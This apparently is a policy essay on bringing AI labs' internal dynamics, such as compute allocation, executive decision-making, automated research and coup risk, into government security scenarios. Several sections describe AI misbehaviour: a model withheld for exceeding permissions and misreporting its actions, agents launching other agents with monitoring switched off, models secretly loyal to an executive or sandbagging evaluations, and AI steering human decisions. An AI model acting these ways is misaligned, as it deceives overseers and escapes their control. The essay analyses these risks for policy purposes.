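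Industry-wide totals would hide much of what a government needs to know. If one of five equally large labs moved 20% of its compute from customers to agents, the industry-wide share for agents would rise by only four percentage points. Averages over time would also hide short periods of heavy use. OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem lasted about 4% of a quarter, so even if it had used half of the company's compute, the quarterly share for agents would have risen by only two points.

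The categories also don't separate safety work from other work. A lab could move half of its experiments from making models safe to making them more capable without changing the reported figure for experiments. Internal inference may likewise include agents that do the company's accounts as well as agents that do research. A government could ask labs to report safety work and research agents separately, though labs might disagree about what counts as safety.

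The metric also doesn't measure how much a lab gets out of each chip. If new software let the lab run twice as many agents on the same hardware, the division of compute wouldn't change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains complicate the metric, and propose also tracking how much compute a lab needs to reach a given level of performance. They also propose measuring the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than staff and other costs. This share is easier to calculate from ordinary accounts, but it can rise because chips have become more expensive or because the lab is paying for a larger training run.

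Governments would also have to trust the numbers. Labs would collect most of them, and a company that feared intervention could understate how much of its research it had automated. An auditor could use cloud suppliers' records to check how much computing power a lab had used, but probably not what the lab had used it for, so the auditor would need to see the lab's own job records.

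## Could a few people in a lab decide the outcome?

A few people in a lab already make choices with large consequences. The managers who divide its compute can change the pace of its research, and an equally small group decides which models to train, use internally and sell. The claim that a few people could use AI to take over a country goes much further. Most ways of doing that would require armed forces that depend on autonomous weapons, and for now armies depend on soldiers.

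### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate, and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Before they decide, the company's own experts draft a report on the risks of its models, as they do every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. After deciding, the two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals already create.

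Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework doesn't name the advisory group's members, according to a 2025 article, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. By then Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the board committee that oversees his decisions.

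| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable | Leadership decides, but a model at the "Critical" risk level needs safeguards during development |
| Internal use | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions, and the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones | Leadership decides, and the "Critical" rule applies whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
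| Release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Leadership decides, but a model at the "High" level needs safeguards first |

These policies deal only with severe risks. Unless such a risk comes up, management decides as usual what to train next and how much compute to give it. This seems to be true across frontier companies. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that consequential decisions there are made by senior people, such as chief executives and chief scientists, and by safety committees.

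Other people at Anthropic can see what the two decision-makers are doing. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. None of this gives staff a veto, but it would make a reckless decision hard to keep secret.

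The rules can change quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that unconditional commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It issued four more versions by July. Some changes added checks. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, both of whom the policy constrains, propose the amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

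### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, particularly at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, the new model did worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations, which tested whether it did only what it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

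OpenAI made this major decision under its own rules. It set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, and under its framework its leaders had the final say. No federal law required it to ask permission either way. If the same executives had accepted the shortfall, a model that was worse at reporting its own actions could have been running in ChatGPT a few weeks later.

The effect on the world was fairly small, though. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes, so the decision delayed the company by a matter of weeks. And deciding not to sell a model doesn't settle whether staff may keep using it, which is the harder question the Oversight Committee faces in *AI 2027*.

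The case is good evidence that a few people's judgement can matter, and some evidence that they will accept a commercial loss for safety. It gives little evidence of what they would do if the loss were permanent.

### How a small group might take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state. The people it worries about include presidents and generals as well as lab executives. (RAND's "The AGI Coup", despite its title, is about AI systems that take over for themselves.)

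The argument depends on AI far more capable than that of 2025. This AI would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could do physical work through robots. The report estimates that a company could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so the copies would amount to 5 to 50 billion workers.

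The plotters first need AI that others lack, because opponents with the same AI could use it to stop them. One company might get far ahead because it automated its research, because its rivals could no longer afford to compete, or because a government merged the leading projects into one. Fewer people inside that company could then have access to its best models. Hundreds of researchers need the best models today to do their jobs, but they wouldn't if AI did the research. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access on grounds of productivity, and a model secretly loyal to the chief executive could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

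Access to advanced models today extends well beyond a few people in a lab. Anthropic's staff, government testers and pilot users all had Claude Mythos Preview before the company announced it. The leading company also changes. By April 2025, three companies had at some point topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a consensus among AI developers that no lab could risk slowing down alone, which would make little sense if one of them had a comfortable lead.

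Having close rivals is less reassuring if research accelerates. If research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. So this step depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion happens. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the danger would remain serious even with several equally capable companies, but would be much greater with one.

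### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines did this work, people plotting a coup would no longer need to persuade anyone. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have succeeded in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

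The report describes four military routes. A head of state could have weapons designed to follow his orders over the law. A lab executive could hide a loyalty in the AI that a military buys, or a group with far better hacking tools could take over the weapons after the military deploys them. The first three routes require widespread autonomous weapons. In the fourth, a company or an official secretly builds a new force.

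As of spring 2026, fully autonomous AI weapons were not in use, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values and control*. That rules out the first three routes, though perhaps not for long. The Pentagon announced an "AI-First" strategy in January, and in March it demonstrated Project Maven, a system that gathers information, makes recommendations and can control military forces.

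The secret army is less plausible. In the report's illustration, a company first raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. Suppliers, power companies and tax authorities would notice. The company could hide what the factories were for, at least until it started making weapons, but it would then have to finish and use the weapons before the government reacted.

A sitting president could do without new weapons. AI could watch opponents, find legal pretexts to prosecute them and run very effective propaganda, while loyal AI systems replaced civil servants who might object. This route needs the least new technology, so it deserves more attention than the robot armies. It is also the route in which a lab's leaders are least likely to be the plotters. They might be among those whose resistance the president has to overcome, because they could refuse to supply the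 AI.

### Making AI loyal to a few

Replacing people helps the plotters only if the AI obeys them. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives an example that doesn't start as a conspiracy. A lab builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to have ethical limits too, but managers say these would hurt productivity. Later the chief executive tells the AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, which may not be illegal. Each generation then passes the loyalty on to the next. When a military inspects the model it wants to buy, the important tampering is already several generations old.

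The report's 2025 view that deception of this kind is basic and easy to discover now looks too optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary production models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". OpenAI's tests did catch GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, but OpenAI wanted to find them. An auditor looking for a loyalty that the chief executive wanted to hide would have a harder job, particularly if the auditor's AI was weaker than the lab's.

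Yet plotters face an alignment problem too. A lab that can't reliably keep a model within its authorised tasks can't be sure that the model will stay loyal during a coup, when a mistake could be fatal to the plotters. *AI-Enabled Coups* recognises this difficulty but warns that a deceptive AI might help with the coup and then take power itself.

Multiplying the chances of each step as if they were independent understates the risk, because exclusive access makes the other steps easier. The plotters can ask a superior AI how to get past each obstacle. If exclusive access, replacement and loyalty each had a 30% chance (an invented figure) and were independent, all three would happen less than 3% of the time. If exclusive access raised the chance of each of the others to 60%, the total would be almost 11%. Some routes also skip a step, since someone who can hack an army's weapons doesn't need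 them to be loyal. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing how much the links between steps can matter.

Labs could make the first and last steps harder. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that works even against senior executives, and Stix and colleagues propose a special board to oversee internal deployment, with rules on who may use which models. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that once AI can automate research, labs will probably need controls that stop everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO" from getting round the rules on internal use. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. It does plan to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, including by employees.

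### What governments and staff can do

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can put a leading lab under severe pressure. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills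 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A company in this position can hardly ignore the state, and the case makes it harder to argue that lab executives could quietly gain more power than their government. But the government was reacting to an open disagreement about a contract. It could not have reacted the same way to a secret project, and the reports that labs must file would not necessarily reveal one. A designation also gives officials no control over what a lab does with its own models.

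The dispute also weakens one of the safeguards against a coup by a head of state. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI companies use their contracts to restrict what governments may do with AI, partly because a government can't change those terms on its own. The government punished Anthropic for seeking such restrictions. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That concern is reasonable, and close to the one about hidden loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But a state that protects itself from a supplier by removing every limit the supplier might impose is more exposed to a coup by its own leaders.

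Employees are another check. On July 28, 2026, staff at the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter on slowing automated research that IFP answered. They warn that AI progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The total later reached about 1,337 (Clark, *Import AI 467*, which reproduces the full letter).

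Support varied widely between companies. On the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's, according to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so they are approximate. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. Senior people were much more likely to sign than others. A copy of the list from that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, of which 267 are anonymous, which suggests that almost a quarter of the signatories saw some risk in signing openly.

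So large numbers of staff can organise across rival companies and be heard in Washington. But they were not defying their employers. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed too, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It is therefore poor evidence of what employees would do if their own chief executive ordered something dangerous. It is better evidence of the limits on executives, some of whom evidently feel unable to slow down without a government's help.

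The power of staff also depends on how much the company needs them. If thousands of researchers threatened to leave a lab today, its leaders would have to listen. The threat would mean much less at a lab where AI did the research.

### Will people keep deciding?

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the process by which labs delegate their research to AI agents until no human takes part. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Labs have gone furthest in delegating the work itself. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

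Review is changing in the same way. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, which is one or two in every thousand. People look at about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Most of this activity is presumably harmless, so the share matters less than whether the monitors pick out the right 50. Companies have begun to test the monitors by planting faults, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

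Human review is also slow in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a crisis produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. They would work faster in a crisis, but perhaps not fast enough.

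Labs delegate decisions to AI less than any other part of their work. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and make consequential choices such as whether to deploy a model. In their summary, however, they treat the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", to 26%, as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including deployment. The figure doesn't support that, because by Anthropic's definition people still supervise work that AI leads, correct its course and approve the results. Claude has, however, taken over many small choices about how to reach a goal.

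There are better signs that decisions are moving from people to agents. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the overall direction. OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Pistillo and colleagues count the weakening of oversight among the decisions that a company might want to reserve for people, so those launches arguably should have needed a person's approval.

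Labs face commercial pressure to reduce the time their AI agents spend waiting for people. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A session that never had to wait would finish in a fifth of the time. The whole lab wouldn't go five times faster, because one person can keep several sessions busy and experiments also take time. But each remaining human approval holds up more work as everything else speeds up. Frontier companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 agents will be able to develop their successors without people.

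People may also keep the authority to decide but lose much of their influence over the decision. In a recent trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. How much influence this shows depends on how often participants would have chosen it anyway. Still, a chief executive who relies on AI to run the experiments and safety tests and to summarise the results has little to go on except the AI's recommendation.

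Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear the end of this process, when a misaligned AI could run a lab with nobody in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses more on the danger of an earlier stage. If labs delegate the work to AI first, then the review, and finally the decisions, ordinary staff lose their role before the executives do. For a time, a handful of people could direct an enormous research organisation with almost nobody able to object. How long that stage lasted would depend on how soon the executives also gave up their decisions, and on whether the AI was really obeying them.

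Pistillo and colleagues want labs to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, and to test whether those people reject deliberately flawed proposals. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. A list of such decisions would help guard against AI that acts without permission. To guard against a small group as well, the list would have to specify how many people must agree to each decision and who outside the group would find out.

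## Would putting labs into security scenarios change the advice?

Putting labs into security scenarios would leave some of the advice as it is and change the rest a good deal. Officials would still want power grids that can survive an attack and a reliable way to reach Beijing. But they would have to step in earlier, and they would need to make arrangements with labs in advance, because nobody can improvise these during a crisis. How much the advice changes depends mainly on how fast research is going when the crisis starts.

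### The case for leaving labs out

An exercise should rehearse decisions that officials make. A National Security Advisor doesn't decide how a company divides its chips, and discussing that question leaves less time for Taiwan. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives this view some historical support by arguing that national security leaders rarely get to choose their problems. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. Since nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to events.

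Chorev and Predd's examples are also a reason to include the labs. They point out that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind those events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms the events might take. Automated research is another foreseeable force, and the companies announce it in advance. Officials need to practise their own decisions that depend on a lab, not how to run one. One such decision is whether to demand access to a model before they have decided what to believe about it.

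A better argument is that a good plan should work however AGI arrives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes such a plan. They think an all-out race is dangerous because countries expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, they propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", rather than to win the race or slow it.

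The resilience half of the plan is still good advice. Backup power for a data centre is worth having whether research continues at the old pace or goes ten times faster. Countering new weapons depends more on what happens in labs. Suppose it takes 18 months to field a countermeasure after a weapon is first seen. If the adversary's AI research is three times as fast as before, the AI behind the weapon will advance in that time as much as it would have in four and a half years at the old pace. The defender can use AI to speed up its own design work, but testing, manufacturing and training soldiers will still take time.

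An unsigned blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that nuclear weapons stay much the same once a country has them, while AGI might keep improving itself. A country could then get through the transition but end up permanently behind. This may not happen, but the plan is weakest if it does. Frelinger and Mueller also worry most about what rivals believe, and whether a rival believes an advantage will last depends partly on how fast it thinks the leading lab is moving.

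Scenario writers can include the labs even though they have little data from inside them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the IFP report that answers the lab employees' letter, describes two sets of measurements that disagreed in August. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. A writer who chose a speed-up that month would have been guessing. But writers also guess at the intentions of Chinese leaders, and they include those in Taiwan exercises despite the lack of data. They can handle uncertainty about the speed-up in the usual way, by trying more than one value for it.

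CNAS stresses that a country also has to turn AGI into power. A July 2026 RAND paper similarly argues that a durable strategy depends less on how a country develops its models than on how it deploys them. If that power comes from shipyards, the few months a model spends inside a lab before its release hardly matter. They matter more for hacking, which doesn't depend on building ships. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models and models anyone can download are about eight months behind the best American ones, and that Chinese organisations will be able to widely use a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Officials who had started preparing six weeks earlier, when the company's staff got the model, would have had about a sixth more time before Chinese organisations could widely use a comparable one.

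The state may take over the labs before AGI arrives, in which case the labs' present habits would matter little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives reasons to expect this. The American government was deeply involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and in 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

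But a government that took over a lab would inherit all four lab dynamics. Officials would have to decide how much compute goes to research agents and who may use the best model, without having practised either decision. They would also have to choose when to take over, which is hard to do well without knowing how far the lab has got. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that security measures for dangerous models should distribute some power as well as concentrate it, for example between intelligence and civilian agencies and between the president and Congress. Officials can't practise dividing power this way in a scenario that begins after the takeover.

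The arguments about resilience and about turning AI into power are the strongest of these, and both are strongest when research is slow.

### A delay in Two Moonshots

In Two Moonshots, an American company tells the government that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI. The script could stay as it is if the briefing added three numbers. Suppose the lab passes the threshold and reports it *d* months later. The government then takes *k* months to act. Research meanwhile goes *m* times as fast as it used to. The progress that AI makes before the government acts, measured in months at the old pace, is

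m × (d + k)

The philosopher Toby Ord reasons the same way in a paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*. He writes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.

With a government that takes three months to act, the results are:

| Research speed-up (m) | Lab reports at once (d = 0) | Lab reports after four months (d = 4) |
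|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 7 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 70 months |

RAND's players in effect use the top row, because they assume technology is much as it is today. The middle row is a little above the defensible range for Anthropic at present, and the bottom row is hard to justify unless AI has taken over all of the research. But the lower rows could become realistic around the time the exercise covers. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead, and Fist and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive as aiming for a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, 15 months from now.

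Anthropic's case falls near the top of the table. Its staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. If the government then takes three months to act, a speed-up of 1.7 brings the total to about seven and a half months of research at the old pace. The total is nearly the same for a lab that keeps quiet for four months but doesn't speed up its research. Officials could cope with either. They would have more trouble with 70 months of progress, 40 of them made before they hear anything. By the time they met to ask whether the company's system was really AGI, the company might have stopped using it long before.

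The best response to the company's claim would change too. If the lab were moving at the old pace, officials could send in experts and wait a month for the results. At ten times that pace, the lab would make ten months' worth of progress while they waited, so it would make sense to limit what it did with the model during the check. Players in the real exercise often wanted to help labs with capital and energy. But every month, a lab moving that fast would already be adding nine months to its lead over a Chinese programme at the old pace. Theft would threaten that lead more than a shortage of electricity would, and Fist and colleagues say that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models.

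A lab's delay in reporting that it has reached a threshold matters even if research hasn't sped up. Suppose Chinese labs reach each threshold eight months after the leading American lab, with unreleased models as well as released ones. If the American lab reports at once and the government takes three months to act, the United States has five months left before China reaches the same threshold. If the lab waits four months to report and the government takes just as long to act, one month is left.

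The formula keeps the speed-up constant, though research would get faster during the delay if its results were used to speed it up. If *m* rose steadily from 3 to 10 over the seven months, it would average 6.5, and the total would be 45.5 months. The rise would eventually stop because, as Ord argues, each generation of models takes some minimum time to train. The formula also assumes a clear threshold that the lab recognises on the day it is crossed, but Mitre and Predd doubt there will be one. AI progress doesn't translate directly into military power, so 70 months of it need not be ten times as dangerous as seven. Three months is also optimistic for any action that requires a new law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee four months after its sponsors introduced it.

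It is still useful for comparing remedies. In the table's worst case, the total is 70 months. If the lab reports at once, the total falls to 30. If the lab still waits four months, but the government can return research to its old pace as soon as it hears, the total is 43. With both remedies, it is three. Early notice and the power to slow research each help much less alone than together, although no real government could slow a lab instantly.

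When *m* is 1, early notice still saves four months, but the power to slow research saves no time. Slowing research also has drawbacks, such as delaying cures for diseases, so a government that expected *m* to stay near 1 would be right not to want that power. Much of the disagreement over whether governments should be able to slow AI is about the value of *m*.

Giving officials such numbers also carries a risk. In Predd and colleagues' account of Two Moonshots, players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and a briefing that gave a tenfold speed-up would probably lead more players to expect one. Frelinger and Mueller blame that expectation for the danger. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unreliable and that there is no obvious point at which to act on it. He prefers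 mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. A reworked exercise should therefore include a slow version as well as a fast one, and should give players a wide range for the speed-up, since real officials would have no better estimate.

### Which recommendations change

| Typical recommendation | With the lab in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Make infrastructure more resilient | Survives, but the slowest defences to build need to come first |
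| Keep crisis channels open with China | Survives, with the labs' research as an added subject |
| Check a company's claim to have AGI | Changes: if research is fast, the lab limits its use of the model during the check |
| Help labs with energy and data | Changes: the government asks for access and better security in return |
| Call the company's chief executive | Changes: officials also need contacts who don't report to that person |
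| Intervene when the company asks for help | Changes: officials start asking questions when staff begin to use the model for research |
| Measure how far labs have automated research | New |
| Agree beforehand what labs will do in a crisis | New |
| Be able to slow research | New |

The advice to build resilience would still hold, because it doesn't matter to a water company why its control systems have failed. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan to find compromised machines and shut them down, according to Smith and colleagues. These would also be worth having if the attackers came from a lab. Fast research does affect which work should come first. In biology, Fist and colleagues argue, attackers mainly lack information, which AI can supply, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment, which take longer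 to get. They want the government to spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens and to keep factories ready to produce countermeasures. They also think resilience raises the level of risk at which slowing AI would become necessary, so even officials who don't want to slow AI have a reason to pay for resilience.

Communication channels with China become more useful if research is fast, because each side has more reason to fear a sudden jump in the other's capabilities. Fist and colleagues want the two governments to use their existing dialogue on AI to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. The guidelines would give officials something specific to discuss in a crisis besides each other's intentions.

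Whom officials call at a lab matters when a small group inside it becomes part of the problem. A chief executive who wants to keep a model in use is a poor source on whether it is safe to do so. At Anthropic, officials might also need to reach the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member or one of the 200 or more employees who see the unredacted risk reports, and they would have to know these people beforehand.

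Some of the advice marked as new has partial precedents. Players in Two Moonshots had already asked for a framework for dealing with labs, although the script included little about what went on inside one. CNAS (2025) recommended better information from AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and contingency plans before it published its four phases of AGI, which leave the labs out. A think tank can therefore omit labs from its scenarios and still include them in its advice, so the omission probably does less harm than the scenarios alone would suggest.

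Leaving the labs out of the scenarios makes the advice less specific. "Strengthen information flows" could mean a report every three months or a phone call the same day, and either might be enough at the old pace of progress. But if progress became ten times faster, a lab could make what used to be two and a half years of progress between quarterly reports. An official who had never played through such a case would have no particular reason to insist on the phone call.

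### Proposals that already include labs

RAND's advice has moved closer to the labs since *Two Moonshots*. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs both an ecosystem in which people live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and a global security architecture stable enough for someone to build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other, so a government that attends only to rivals abroad is neglecting one of the two. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese translation of the paper for Fudan University, was most struck by its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". That shared aim is a modest basis for cooperation, but a lab that accelerated in secret would threaten it in both countries.

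These aims are too general to help an official decide what to ask a lab. A later RAND strategy, which Clark also summarises, is more specific. It mainly aims to keep options open while nobody knows how AI will develop. It recommends ways to monitor the capabilities of the most advanced systems, and the compute behind them, at home and abroad. It also recommends technology to verify agreements and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. The strategy rests on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people can coexist with advanced AI, whether they can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes. The research speed-up affects at least the first and fourth of these, though it isn't one of the five.

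The IFP report is the most detailed attempt to plan for automated research itself. Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations and hold each to five tests. For example, a measure should target only serious and irreversible harms, and it should have few downsides or bring other benefits if automated research turns out to be harmless. This is a sensible way to deal with an unknown speed-up, and it is close to Frelinger and Mueller's wish for a plan that works whatever course AGI development takes.

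The two differ on slowing research. Frelinger and Mueller don't propose changing its pace. Fist and colleagues propose that the government use their thresholds to steer labs away from the riskiest automated research. They don't think today's automation justifies this, and they stress that research under such limits could still be much faster than it is now. They want the Commerce Department's testing centre to write the guidelines with the labs in advance. Labs and officials wouldn't have to follow the guidelines exactly, since most of the value would come from planning together for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. RAND's exercises have almost the same name, but this planning would include the labs.

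The guidelines would have to settle some awkward questions, several of which Clark lists from a new research agenda on pacing AI: who has the authority to decide that a lab has crossed a threshold; how much error is acceptable for the sake of speed; who, if anyone, may continue the restricted work; and how anyone will know when to lift the restriction. Any of these would make a good second turn for Two Moonshots. They are also decisions for officials, which answers the first objection to including labs.

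Fist and colleagues also want the government to understand labs better. They would raise the testing centre's budget from $10 million a year to at least $84 million, place some of its staff inside the companies, and let it sign contracts with labs for safety and security work. Staff inside a lab would shorten *d*, because they could see a new model come into use, and contracts signed in advance would shorten *k*. The danger is that officials who work beside a lab's researchers every day may come to share their view of the risks.

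The government has tried to get such information before. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it wide powers over industry, to collect information privately from AI developers. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalized it. A programme now gives it access to new models 30 days early. If the 30 days count back from release, officials would have received Mythos Preview 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. Executive Order 14409 also provides for "trusted partners" with early access, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that nobody has set criteria for choosing them.

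One bill before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals directly with the research speed-up. As Fist and colleagues describe it, the bill would require a report on an unreleased model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. California's law has no such requirement. The bill's wording may also leave a gap, because a lab that told its model to automate research could argue that the model had done nothing unprompted.

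The ability to slow research is the furthest from ready. American law could probably restrain American labs today, but that alone might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. An agreement with China would need ways to check how each side uses its chips. One method is to infer the type of work from a data centre's electricity use, since training and serving customers draw power in different patterns. Another is to rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the owner declared, much as a tax authority audits a few returns. None of these methods is mature, and Fist and colleagues think that barely 50 people in the world work on them. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a repeated finding that governments must develop tools like these long before a crisis.

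AI-safety forecasters want much the same things in a different order. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* puts the government's understanding first and preparation for international coordination second. Understanding comes first because in 2025 only a handful of people in all three branches knew what was going on. The forecasters and the security planners disagree more about when superintelligence will arrive than about what a government should be able to see, so an official who doubted that it was close could still accept most of the AI Futures Project's list and most of IFP's.

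### What a scenario should state

A scenario can state its assumptions about labs without turning into a story about them. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out eight possible worlds and asks strategists to state their hidden assumptions, such as whether AI is heading for superintelligence and how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. Five more assumptions would cover the labs. Most of the signposts below come from the measurements that Fist and colleagues want companies to publish.

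| Assumption to state | Example | Signpost that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| How fast research is going | 1.7 times the old pace, and steady | The lab's unreleased models improve more each quarter than the last |
| How long staff have had the best model | Six weeks | The gap in test scores between internal and public models widens |
| How much compute goes to AI research | A tenth to research agents | Experiments that AI designed take a growing share |
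| Who decides to use, release or stop a model | Two executives, who inform the board | People review a shrinking share of the work they delegate to AI |
| When the government hears, and how soon it can act | After six weeks, then three months | Officials learn of a new model from the press |

The five examples describe a lab much like Anthropic in late 2026, and a writer could replace any of them. They fit on one page of a briefing. A writer who thinks none of them matters to a blockade of Taiwan can say so on that page, where a player who disagrees can object.
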